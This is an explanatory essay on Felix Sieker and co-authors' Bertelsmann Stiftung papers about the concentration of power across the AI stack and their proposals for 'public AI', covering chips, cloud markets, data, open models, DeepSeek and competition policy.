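# Felix Sieker on the concentration of power across the AI stack

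## Who is Felix Sieker, and what is the AI stack?

Felix Sieker is a project manager at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh, Germany, and writes about who controls the infrastructure behind artificial intelligence. In papers from 2025 and 2026, nearly all co-authored, Sieker argues that a handful of companies hold the computing power, cloud services, data and models that AI depends on, and that this weakens democratic control over the technology. Sieker's proposed remedy is "public AI", meaning AI infrastructure that is open to all on fair terms, serves public goals and stays under public control. The argument depends on viewing AI as a "stack" of layers, in which the upper layers cannot work without the lower ones.

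Sieker came to the subject from the study of work. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's profile, *Dr. Felix Sieker*, Sieker studied sociology, politics and economics at Zeppelin University and comparative social policy at Oxford. In 2021 Sieker completed a doctorate at the Hertie School in Berlin, with a dissertation on platform companies and their role in the digital transformation of work. Before joining the foundation, Sieker also freelanced for the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs and worked at the High-Tech Forum, a committee that advised the German government on innovation strategy. An earlier reframe[Tech] biography gives Sieker's main question at the foundation as how to make the benefits of automated decision systems more visible. The current profile lists AI policy and investment in AI infrastructure instead. Sieker's later work seems to continue the dissertation's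 interest in companies that other businesses depend on, though a dissertation topic is limited evidence of this.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is an operating foundation, which mostly runs its own projects instead of handing out grants. mySociety, a British civic technology charity, counts it among the largest in Europe. Sieker's project there, reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good, grew out of an older one on the ethics of algorithms. Julia Gundlach and Lajla Fetic announced the change on the reframe[Tech] blog in September 2022. The project publishes policy papers, whose readers write laws or allocate budgets.

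### The texts and their authors

The fullest statement is *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a 74-page white paper dated 20 May 2025. It explains how generative AI works, examines the bottlenecks that keep public bodies from building their own, and proposes policies for "policymakers and funders". Sieker's co-authors are Alek Tarkowski of the think tank Open Future, which supported the paper; Lea Gimpel of the Digital Public Goods Alliance; and Cailean Osborne of the Oxford Internet Institute. Not all of the eighteen named reviewers were independent. One directed the programme in which Sieker works, another came from Open Future, and a third came from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose ALIA project the paper presents as an example of fully public AI.

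On the same day Sieker published a short blog post under his name alone, *Who Shapes AI – and Who Should?* (2025), which condenses the white paper. In *Built for Purpose?*, a 39-page brief published on 22 October 2025, Julia Christina Hess of the think tank interface and Sieker ask whether the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, data centres with 100,000 or more advanced AI chips each, would find enough users. In December 2025 Sieker, Tarkowski and two of the white paper's reviewers, Albert Cañigueral and Luca Cominassi, restated the case in *Public AI: Policies for democratic and sustainable AI infrastructures* on the OECD's AI policy site.

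*European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), the most recent and shortest of the main texts, applies the white paper's ideas to the EU's own programmes. The 12-page brief is dated 13 January 2026, and Sieker presented it that day at a lunch event in the European Parliament, which two members of the parliament hosted with the foundation, Open Future, Mozilla and the Democratic Tech Alliance (Open Future, *Public AI and Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). Sieker later discussed the brief with the researcher Federico Plantera for an article from Estonia's e-Governance Academy.

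Tarkowski and Sieker say in the brief that they treat AI as a "normal technology", meaning that they set aside both the enthusiasm and the warnings about existential risk and look at the dependencies AI creates now. They are choosing a subject as much as making a forecast. They worry about who owns and steers the infrastructure, and they write little in these papers about the possibility that nobody will be able to steer the systems at all, which some people consider the larger danger.

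Sieker wrote so much of this work jointly that it is hard to separate Sieker's own views from those of the co-authors. Sieker is listed first of the four authors on the white paper, but its title pages don't show who wrote which chapter. Hess is listed first on the gigafactory brief, and Open Future's page for the January brief lists Tarkowski as author "with" Sieker. The white paper also adapts at least one central idea from earlier work at Open Future: its test for whether digital infrastructure counts as public (what access it gives, what goals it serves, who controls it). Claims in the white paper therefore belong to all four authors, and claims in each brief to its two authors.

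Sieker speaks for himself in the blog post and in the remarks that Plantera quotes in *What Public AI can contribute to the future of AI-enabled public services*. Where they can be compared, these statements agree with his joint ones. Sieker told Plantera that controlling the entire technology stack is neither possible nor desirable and that sovereignty should mean resilience; Tarkowski and Sieker also define sovereignty as resilience. This agreement shows that Sieker holds the view himself, but it adds no evidence that the view is right, since the same few people are repeating it.

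### From a chip to an answer

When a resident asks the chatbot on a town's website which papers to bring to register a new address, the reply depends on every layer of the AI stack. Hess and Sieker sketch a similar case, a "citizen services copilot" that a public agency builds on a model it licenses from a provider.

Compute is the bottom layer of the stack. A chatbot's model breaks the question into tokens, often pieces of words, and calculates its reply one token at a time, using a vast number of simple calculations for each. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of task, largely in sequence, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that engineers first developed for video games, performs thousands of calculations at once. Hess and Sieker put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, at four quadrillion operations per second. Programmers also need software to use these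 chips. Nvidia has offered its own, CUDA, since 2007, and the most popular tools for building AI now fit it so closely that rival chips have trouble gaining users.

A large model needs many such chips working together in a data centre, which provides fast connections between them, storage, electricity and cooling. Sieker and colleagues count the chips, their software and the data centres as one layer. The amount of computing needed depends on the job. Hess and Sieker cite estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 20,000 to 24,000 GPUs of an older type for about three months, and that 100,000 H100s could have done the same in four days. Answering one resident's question takes a tiny fraction of that computing, but the town pays for every question. Longer answers cost more, as do answers from "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before they reply.

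The town owns none of these machines. It uses them through a cloud company, often indirectly, because the model provider rents computing power or has its own. The largest cloud companies are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Hess and Sieker also describe "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out GPUs for AI, many of which started out mining cryptocurrency. The white paper has no separate layer for the cloud. Those who cannot build a data centre get their compute through the cloud, and most finished models reach their users through it too. A cloud company can therefore operate at several levels of the stack. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres and trains models, while Amazon and Microsoft have backed the model developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

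The next layer is data. The answer depends on training that took place long before the resident typed anything. In pre-training, a developer runs huge datasets through the model so that it picks up general patterns of language. This usually happens once per base model and can use thousands of chips for weeks. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example with human judgements of which replies are better. The town can then fine-tune the model on its own regulations and frequently asked questions, which is a far smaller job.

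Sieker and colleagues classify data by who can access it. Platform companies hold private data that their users generate. Developers scrape public data from the web or take it from collections such as Common Crawl. Openly licensed data, such as Wikipedia's, comes with clearer legal permission. The town knows its own regulations well, but it may be unable to find out what data the model was pre-trained on.

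Training produces the model, which consists of an architecture (the general design of the network) and parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted). The town's chatbot runs on a foundation model, which a developer has trained on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The application sits on top of the model and consists of the chat window and the code that passes the question to the model and displays the reply.

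Sources differ on the number of layers. The white paper's diagram has four (compute, data, models and applications), but the paper concentrates on the first three because applications lie "downstream" and depend on them. Tarkowski and Sieker list five, adding software as a layer that cuts across the other four. The white paper notes that others have proposed layers for safeguards or talent. The stack is a loose picture, since data does not rest on chips in the way that a model does and is closer to an ingredient. This does little harm as long as the stack is used to ask who depends on whom.

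### Closed, open-weight and fully open-source models

What the town can do with its model depends heavily on what the developer has released.

| Type of model | What the developer releases | What the town can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an API, a channel for sending requests to the developer's servers | Use the model on the developer's terms and at the developer's price | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
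| Open-weight | The architecture and trained parameters, usually with some documentation but without the training data | Run and adapt the model on computers of its choosing, within the licence | DeepSeek-R1; Meta's Llama models, under a more restrictive licence |
| Fully open-source | The parameters, code, training data and documentation, all under open-source licences | Also examine how the developer made the model and, with enough compute, repeat the training | OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI |

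Companies use "open source" for much of this range, and critics call it "open-washing" when a model doesn't qualify for the label. Sieker and colleagues use "open model" broadly, to include open-weight models, and reserve "open source" for complete releases. They write that very few state-of-the-art models qualified as open source in early 2025. Their three categories are a simplification, since one framework they cite splits a model into 16 components that a developer may release or withhold. The OECD has since also treated openness as a matter of degree. Its 2026 discussion paper for the G7 defines openness by how available and accessible the key components and documents are across the whole stack, Digital Watch reports in *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

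Published parameters are valuable even without the training data. Within a week of the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model, according to the white paper, developers had shared more than 500 modified versions, most of them compressed to run on less hardware. A town that uses an open model can change its cloud company and keep its chatbot, whereas a town with a closed model depends more on the provider. Sieker told Plantera that API prices are "okay so far" but could rise, and compared the position to European administrations' reliance on Microsoft Office. Open models can also create a different dependence, as Sieker said in the same conversation that the only leading ones available to those administrations are Chinese. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it.

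### Why think in layers?

The white paper uses the stack to show dependences like that last one. Sieker and colleagues argue that power can build up at any one layer, and that a layered view shows both where it is and how it affects the rest of the system. If the chip supplier raises its prices, the cloud company pays more, then the model provider does, and eventually so does the town, even though it has never signed a contract with a chip maker.

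According to the white paper, companies can exploit this in two ways. One is vertical integration, in which a firm tries to own every layer from the data centre to the product. The other is to dominate a single layer and encourage competition in the ones around it, so that neighbouring products become cheap and plentiful while the profit goes to the firm that controls the bottleneck. In the second case, a regulator who looked only at chatbots would see a competitive market and might conclude that there was no problem. But the town could choose among ten models and indirectly pay the same chip company whichever one it picked. I think this is the best argument for the layered view, because counting competitors in any one market would miss this kind of power.

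However, control of one layer does not fully determine what happens in the layers above it. DeepSeek also used R1 to train much smaller models to imitate its reasoning, a technique called distillation. Sieker and colleagues conclude that concentrated compute does not automatically lead to a lasting concentration of capability, since developers can transfer a good model's abilities to cheaper ones. But someone has to build the large model first and then choose to publish it. The white paper cites an estimate that DeepSeek itself was running around 50,000 GPUs and had spent $1.6 billion on its infrastructure.

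## How do a few firms control the stack, and why is that a governance problem?

The estimated 50,000 GPUs behind DeepSeek's models came from a supply chain that depends on just one or two companies at several points. Sieker and colleagues trace similar bottlenecks through the whole AI stack and argue that the firms that control them can set the terms for everyone else, and that this harms democracy as well as customers. Their evidence is strongest at the bottom of the stack. Further up, newcomers enter the market more often, and the claim that a few companies are in control depends more on which companies one counts.

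### Chips and their software

Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI developers use, but it does not make them. It relies mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to the white paper, TSMC held 90% of the market for advanced logic chips (the kind that do calculations) in 2024. It invested more than $30 billion that year. TSMC in turn needs machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine has more than 100,000 components and costs roughly €350 million.

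Nvidia is more exposed to competition than ASML, since Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips, but its CUDA software protects it. In 2012 researchers used CUDA to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the start of the deep-learning era, and cut the training time from weeks to hours. Programmers have written tools for CUDA ever since, and it runs only on Nvidia's chips. AMD, a rival chip designer, offers a similar open-source alternative, ROCm, but it has far fewer users. A team that switches to AMD might save money on hardware, but it has to adapt and retest its code and give up tools that other people keep improving for CUDA. As long as most teams stay with Nvidia, CUDA's tools remain better, which gives other teams a reason to stay.

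### Data centres and the three clouds

Developers want these chips by the tens of thousands because of "scaling laws". In a 2020 paper, OpenAI researchers including Jared Kaplan found that language models improved predictably when developers increased model size, training data and computing power together. The relationship is a power law, so each time developers want to cut a model's prediction error by the same percentage, they have to multiply the resources by the same factor. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training runs had been growing 2.5-fold a year.

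Building the whole AI stack is so expensive that in early 2025 Sieker and colleagues counted only five companies that could afford it: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In 2024, xAI built a data centre that started with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and had 200,000 by the end of the year. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and similar companies spent about $218 billion on physical infrastructure that year, and in January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. Public supercomputers are not a substitute, because they serve many fields of research and rarely have capacity to run a finished service such as a town's chatbot.

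Almost everyone else rents cloud infrastructure, mostly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three companies took 61% of worldwide business spending on it in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Total quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $107 billion in that time. Their combined share was still 63% in the last quarter of 2025, with Amazon at 28%, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14%, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

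*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) uses Synergy's data to report that cloud spending had reached $168 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier, Amazon's was three points lower, and Microsoft's was also somewhat lower. If Synergy measured the market in the same way in both years, the three firms' combined share did not rise. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts that combined share at 67% for the previous quarter, but this higher figure may refer to a narrower market. The three have probably kept a little over 60% of a market that has more than doubled since 2023. Amazon's cloud business alone took in $46 billion in the third quarter, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

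### Data and models

At the data layer, power comes from owning the platforms where people write, watch and shop. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can train models on material from their own platforms, and OpenAI and Anthropic can use conversations with their chatbots. In March 2025 Elon Musk's xAI merged with his social network X.

More and more websites refuse to let AI companies copy their pages, according to research that Sieker and colleagues cite from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training datasets. This probably hurts latecomers most, because companies that copied the pages years ago still have them. Tarkowski and Sieker add that European developers have to follow privacy and copyright rules that their larger rivals often disregard.

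These examples are not measurements, and none of the texts gives a market share for data. There are partial substitutes, such as synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. Sieker and colleagues doubt that it can replace varied human material for the most capable models.

The cost of a model includes the cost of the layers below it, and models quickly become outdated. A government might pay for a leading model and find a year later that commercial ones have overtaken it. However, 66% of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, according to the white paper. There is still a shortage of open models that can match the best closed ones.

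### Circular money and the "natural monopoly"

The hyperscalers also finance many of their own customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends $800 million of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company gets most of its money back as revenue, keeps its stake, and gains a customer whose software runs on its machines.

Sieker and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* estimate that the three hyperscalers supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. They add that most of the capital AI start-ups raise, "up to 80-90% in early rounds", flows back to the hyperscalers' clouds. The second figure is much less reliable. It comes from a post that investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in January 2023, before the start-ups had raised most of the $27 billion, so it can't describe where that money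 went. Tarkowski and Sieker still used the 2023 funding figure in January 2026.

Circular funding is not harmful in itself, since the start-up gets computing power it might not otherwise be able to afford. It becomes harmful if the deal makes it hard for the start-up to leave or gives the investor influence over a potential rival. The economist Cecilia Rikap, whom Sieker and colleagues cite, argues that the large firms do gain such influence, because their investments give them early access to knowledge and a say in research agendas, even where they don't own the start-up.

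The white paper goes further and says AI has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network would double the cost and deliver no extra water. An AI developer likewise spends heavily on chips, data and training before it earns anything, and the firm with the most users can spread that cost across more of them. Early leaders also collect data from their users, and customers who have built on one cloud find it expensive to move to another.

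Much of this is right, but "natural monopoly" is too strong a term. Training a model is a one-off cost, but every question it answers adds to the cost of running it. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT cost up to $700,000 a day to run in 2023. When costs rise with every extra customer, size brings less of an advantage. The cloud market doesn't look like a natural monopoly either. Google has been gaining on the leader, and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, went from almost no revenue to Synergy's top ten in about two years. Tarkowski and Sieker write that first-mover advantages are diminishing, which is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly in models. ASML is the only company in this account with no competitor. "Oligopoly", a market with a few large sellers, fits the evidence better, and the white paper also uses that word.

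The texts also disagree about who the few firms are. In the reframe[Tech] blog post of May 2025, Sieker writes that model developers including OpenAI and Anthropic control the computing capacity, training data and cloud services that AI depends on. The white paper published the same day says that OpenAI and Anthropic could not build the whole stack and so had to partner with hyperscalers. The white paper was more accurate at the time. A regulator who thinks model developers control the infrastructure that hyperscalers provide to them will look for the bottleneck in the wrong place.

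Since then the two groups have moved closer together. Haranas reports that Synergy named OpenAI among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. A company can sell computing power it rents from others, so these rankings don't show who owns the machines.

### Does DeepSeek undermine the diagnosis?

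According to Sieker and colleagues, the $5.6 million training cost cited for DeepSeek covered only the final training run. In early 2025 many commentators took that figure as evidence that AI capability no longer depended on money. They reasoned that if a newcomer could match the leaders for that price, the high cost of compute would no longer protect the leaders from competition.

Sieker and colleagues agree that DeepSeek found real savings. Its model uses a "mixture of experts" design, which has many specialised parts and runs only the relevant ones at each step. Its engineers also reduced the amount of data that moves between memory and processor, because US export controls had limited them to slower Nvidia chips. But Sieker and colleagues conclude that the episode confirms the economics of frontier AI, since a developer still needs computing power on the scale of the large commercial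 labs. They also expect cheaper AI to increase use so much that total demand for computing rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

This is a good answer to the claim that leading models have become cheap to build, but it doesn't address the more modest objection that most users never need to build one. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. A town that wants a chatbot to explain how to register an address can accept that delay, and the developer can't take back a copy the town has downloaded. For everyday uses like this, users are less dependent at the model layer than Tarkowski and Sieker suggest.

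But the town can't count on getting the next model, because a handful of companies decide whether to keep publishing and may stop when it no longer suits them. Distillation has a similar weakness, since a developer needs a closed model's answers to imitate it, and the provider can refuse access. So the diagnosis is stronger for chips and data centres than for models. This makes the case for public AI slightly awkward, because it depends on leading models being too hard to build for the market to supply a public alternative, yet easy enough for governments to build one.

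### Europe's dependence

Tarkowski and Sieker see the concentration as geographical too. They report that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services and that 83% of it, about €219 billion, goes to US providers. This estimate comes from an April 2025 study by Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology. Because the figures cover cloud and software services in general, they show how much Europe already relies on the companies that now deliver AI tools, but they don't measure dependence on AI itself.

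The brief also reports that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States, $19 billion in the EU and $9 billion in China. Tarkowski and Sieker rightly present these figures as a sign of American dominance. But private investment was twice as high in the EU as in China in a year when Chinese developers were producing much stronger models than European ones, so a shortage of private money can't fully explain Europe's position.

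By June 2025, developers had trained 33 AI models with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to data from the research group Epoch AI. Two were European, both from the French company Mistral.

However, training compute is only a rough guide to capability. It doesn't reflect better algorithms, such as the ones that saved DeepSeek computing power, or the extra computing that reasoning models do while they answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the 10²⁵ mark in 2023, so the 33 models counted vary widely in ability. The count is good evidence that few European companies have trained models at large scale, but it doesn't reliably show how far behind they are.

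Better algorithms may only move the concentration of power elsewhere. If algorithms matter a great deal, part of the leading labs' advantage is their researchers' knowledge, which the white paper's three core layers leave out. Sieker and colleagues warn that researchers who can't get enough computing power at universities may leave for well-funded corporate labs, so the firms with the most chips may still find the best algorithms.

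The AI stack also depends on a European company, ASML, because no one can make the most advanced AI chips without its machines. Tarkowski and Sieker overlook this when they open their brief by saying that non-European companies control the entire life cycle of the technology.

### From market power to democratic control

Tarkowski and Sieker think concentration in AI threatens self-government because AI is used in public administration, schools, hospitals, energy grids and defence, and in the media through which people form political opinions. Few people say the same of large airliners, though two companies make most of them. Governments that have no credible alternative come to depend on an AI provider's technical choices, prices and business model. The town's provider might withdraw the model that its staff have tested, raise the price, or change which questions the chatbot won't answer.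 These are ordinary commercial decisions, and no elected official has a part in them. The town may have to accept them if there are few similar suppliers to switch to.

Public oversight is also weak. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data or repeat the training, so a public authority has to rely largely on what the company tells it. Most university researchers lack the computing power to provide an independent check. Legislators can still demand disclosure from a private company, and a regulator may find it easier to supervise a few firms than many. Tarkowski and Sieker reply that regulation alone will not solve the problem. They have a point, since a government can't easily threaten a company that its hospitals can't do without.

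Sieker and colleagues also write that AI systems increasingly reflect the values and incentives of their makers, though they offer little evidence. Küsters (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, a paper for the think tank cep, offers more and describes how it happens. Training data from the web overrepresents English-language and Western material. Companies then place filters and hidden instructions between the model and the user. Even when an answer is factually correct, its wording can persuade. Küsters cites an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, in which AI suggestions pushed participants' writing towards Western norms.

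The filters are the part that a company controls most directly. Küsters describes an informal test from January 2025 in which DeepSeek's R1 model gave a nuanced answer on whether Taiwan is a nation state when it ran on a laptop. The answer was vaguer through DeepSeek's own app and evasive through another company's service. This is thin evidence, but it illustrates how a company could change the politics of an answer without changing the model. It also suggests that people who have the model's parameters can get around the filter, which is an argument for open models.

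More competition would not fix all of this, because ten rival firms that trained on the same web pages would share the same slant. But concentration gives a single decision more reach, since one company's new filter can change the answers millions of people receive on the same day.

Küsters writes from the tradition of ordoliberalism, a German school of economics that wants the state to keep private power dispersed so that both markets and democracy can work. Küsters starts from this market-friendly position and reaches a similar conclusion, which gives the democratic argument some support.

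### AI as a "normal technology"

The argument so far deliberately does not depend on AI becoming superhuman. Sieker and colleagues took the phrase "normal technology" from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Tarkowski and Sieker, who also use it, worry that talk of superintelligence draws governments into a race for computing power that Europe can't win, whereas the cost of a normal technology has to be justified by the documented needs it meets. The premise also widens the argument's audience, because someone who thinks superintelligence is hype can still agree that a town should not depend on one supplier.

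The brief also expects AI's effects on society to be gradual, but AI's abilities have not been growing gradually. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Epoch AI points to a similar acceleration later that year on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. The speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that organisations adopt new tools slowly however capable the tools are, which a benchmark can't disprove.

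If AI keeps improving at this rate, being a few months behind may become a much greater disadvantage for open models. The delay hardly affects a town's chatbot, but it could matter a great deal where AI does research or finds security flaws. Open models would then offer less protection against concentrated power than they do now.

The risk of losing control of AI systems, which the premise sets aside, also complicates the case for openness. Publishing capable models is an attractive way to spread power if AI is a normal technology, but if some future model turns out to be dangerous, its developer will not be able to recall the copies.

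## What remedies do Sieker and the co-authors propose?

Sieker and the co-authors define public AI with three tests, which they apply to each layer of the stack. A component has "public attributes" if anyone can use it, through an open licence or open standards that let it work with other systems. It has "public functions" if it serves a public goal such as better health care, especially where companies have little reason to invest. It is under "public control" if the public or its institutions govern, oversee, fund or produce it.

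A component can pass one of these tests and still fall well short of being public. An advertising company can download an open model and use it purely for profit. A private firm can do something useful for the public with a closed system that outsiders cannot inspect. A government can own a supercomputer and give time on it to whoever asks first, with no public goal in mind. The town's chatbot serves a public function by helping residents register their addresses, but if it runs on a closed model, the town can neither examine that model nor influence its development.

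Tarkowski and Sieker keep the three tests but widen the third, so that public control can also mean that citizens take part in governance or that the public holds majority stakes in successful innovations. A majority stake gives the public far more power than a right of oversight, so two projects could both pass the test and differ greatly in who makes the decisions.

### The gradient of publicness

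Few projects pass all three tests at every layer, mainly because nearly all need commercial chips and data centres. Sieker and colleagues therefore place projects on a six-level scale, the gradient of publicness, and rate each level on the three tests.

| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial components with public attributes | PyTorch, AI software that Meta released as open source | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
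| 2. Commercial infrastructure with public attributes and functions | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 4. Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Full stack on commercial compute | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least over compute |
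| 6. Full public stack | Spain's ALIA | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The ratings don't rise steadily with the levels. Common Voice's level matches or beats ALIA's on every test, and ranks lower only because a dataset is one ingredient while ALIA covers the whole stack. The scale therefore combines how public something is with how much of the stack it covers. The role of public control is also unclear. Sieker and colleagues call it "the minimum necessary condition" for publicness, which would rule out OLMo because its public control is low, yet they put OLMo on the second-highest level.

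Sieker and colleagues also give two different accounts of where OLMo was trained. To justify level 5, they write that the Allen Institute trained the model on Google's Augusta computing cluster. Ten pages later they present OLMo as a success for public compute because the institute trained it on LUMI, a European public supercomputer. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), who built the first version, write in *OLMo* that they used up to 256 machines with four AMD chips each at LUMI and 27 machines with eight Nvidia chips each from the company MosaicML. So the LUMI account is true of the 2024 model but leaves out the commercial cluster. The Google cluster was probably used for a later version, such as OLMo 2.

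"OLMo" is thus a family of models with different histories, and one level can't describe them all. The level also matters less to users than it seems to, because a town that downloads OLMo gets the same published parameters and training data whoever owns the computer used to train it. The owner matters for the next version, because a commercial partner can raise its price or withdraw. A funder can use the gradient to see that OLMo's weak point is compute and that more open licences would not help, but not to judge whether the model is any good or whether anyone uses it.

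Sieker and colleagues describe full public stacks, the top level, as free of commercial dependencies, but a public supercomputer still runs on chips that a company designed. They also concede that "few – if any" existing projects fully meet their definition.

Groeneveld and colleagues used two kinds of chip to check that their code ran equally well on both, and the two runs produced nearly identical results. This is modest but encouraging evidence that developers can avoid Nvidia's hold on them through CUDA. A team that plans for it from the start can train a model on AMD's chips without losing quality, at least at the size of this one, which had 7 billion parameters compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion.

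### Compute, data and models

Sieker and colleagues propose a "pathway" for each of the three core layers. For compute, they want governments to guarantee computing time to fully open-source projects and to universities, and to coordinate their supercomputers across borders so that countries don't duplicate each other's work. They would attach conditions to public money, such as a duty to publish the results. They also want governments to find out who needs how much computing power before building anything. This is sensible, because a government that starts from the number of chips it can afford may build a machine that doesn't meet anyone's needs.

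The data pathway costs less and depends more on rules. Companies have trained models on material from volunteers and public institutions, often giving nothing back, and the Wikimedia Foundation reports that AI companies' automated traffic has become a financial burden. Publishing more data would not solve this. Sieker and colleagues propose data commons, in which a trusted institution looks after datasets, the communities concerned help to govern them, and licences steer their use towards public benefit. Some datasets would be open to everyone, while others, such as health records, would be limited to approved users.

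This protection is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. A developer who trains on restricted health records can't publish them, and so can't release a fully open-source model. Governments would have to choose between openness and protection for each dataset. Sieker and colleagues also want everyone who benefits from public AI to follow its principles in what they build with it, but an open-source licence lets people use the work for any purpose. Some licences require modified versions to stay open, which helps, but none can require a company to serve the public interest.

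At the model layer, Sieker and colleagues ask governments to secure at least one capstone model that is permanently open, democratically governed, and at or near the frontier of AI capabilities. Researchers, companies and public agencies could all build on it. They would accept a model from any country, as long as it meets open-source standards. They also want small, specialised models that cost less to train and run. One example is SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, because the large commercial developers had neglected those languages.

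Four further measures support the pathways: training people, researching less power-hungry kinds of AI, maintaining open-source software, and turning public models into working services. Maintaining open-source software is probably the best value for money. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for the upkeep of widely used open-source tools, has supported more than 100 technologies with a little over €37 million, about a tenth of the price of one of ASML's chip-making machines.

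### Why coordinate instead of owning everything?

An earlier American proposal, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, went much further, calling for an AI stack that the government would fund, own and operate. Sieker and colleagues prefer what they call orchestration, in which public institutions set goals and conditions and then coordinate universities, companies, non-profits and volunteers.

They have practical reasons for this. Hardly any country could reproduce the chip supply chain, so almost no state could own the whole stack. Open-source AI is also already a joint effort, in which one group publishes a dataset, another trains a model on it and hundreds more adapt the model. A central state laboratory could easily cut itself off from that work. Sieker and colleagues add that a government's ability to steer others matters more than its ability to produce things itself.

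The obvious objection to public AI is that governments can't hire enough good engineers or buy hardware fast enough to compete with the leading companies. This is a serious problem for the Vanderbilt plan. It is less serious for the white paper, which leaves much of the work to people who already do it. But the objection still applies to the capstone model, because somebody has to employ a team that can train near-frontier models repeatedly.

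Coordination also makes it harder to know who is responsible. Sieker and colleagues list several possible models for the coordinating institution, including a "BBC for AI", a "CERN for AI" (after the European physics laboratory) and an Airbus-style alliance of companies, but deliberately choose none of them. These institutions would work very differently. A public broadcaster has to guard its independence from the government, whereas CERN answers to its member states.

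Someone has to decide which questions a public model will refuse to answer, and a government that controlled a widely used model could be tempted to shape its answers, just as a company could. In its proposal for public AI, which Sieker and colleagues discuss, the Mozilla Foundation warns against leaving AI's future to either Big Tech or national governments. Openness offers some protection because people who dislike the official version can change their own copy, but most people will use the official version. Calling a model "democratically governed" means little until someone specifies who appoints the people in charge and who can overrule them.

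### How much weight does competition policy carry?

Competition policy is a surprisingly small part of the recommendations, given that the diagnosis is about market power. The Vanderbilt proposal also included rules to stop companies from controlling several connected layers of the stack and to make them treat all customers equally. Sieker and colleagues describe these rules and credit Vanderbilt with the strongest argument for tackling concentrated power, but they recommend nothing similar. They think that even hoping to reshape AI markets through public investment may be unrealistic, and would rather reduce dependence and build an independent public capacity.

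Tarkowski and Sieker take a similar position. They cite a roadmap from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, on using competition policy to keep AI open, but only as evidence that the hyperscalers control several layers. They write that public AI puts public goals ahead of "market competition for its own sake". However, they call open-sourcing "a pro-competition measure", because European businesses could use publicly funded models without becoming dependent on a new supplier.

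Interoperability matters more to them. It is part of the definition of public AI, and Tarkowski and Sieker want open standards that let commercial and non-commercial models work together. But these standards mainly make public components easier to use. Neither text recommends a rule that would force hyperscalers to make it easier to leave their clouds.

The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz (2026), an expert commission that advised Germany's economics ministry, relies much more on competition law in its final report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*. It recommends strictly enforcing the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms, and wants the act to cover AI applications and the dominant cloud services. It also asks for closer scrutiny of partnerships, minority investments and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's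 key staff instead of buying the start-up.

These last proposals address the circular investments that Sieker and the co-authors complain about. In the report's academic commentary, Rupprecht Podszun and colleagues explain that Germany's competition authority could not review Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI or its hiring of almost all of Inflection AI's staff, because neither start-up did enough business in Germany at the time. They suggest that the authority should also consider the business a start-up is likely to do there in future. A capstone model would do nothing about deals like these, so the absence of merger control is a gap in Sieker's programme.

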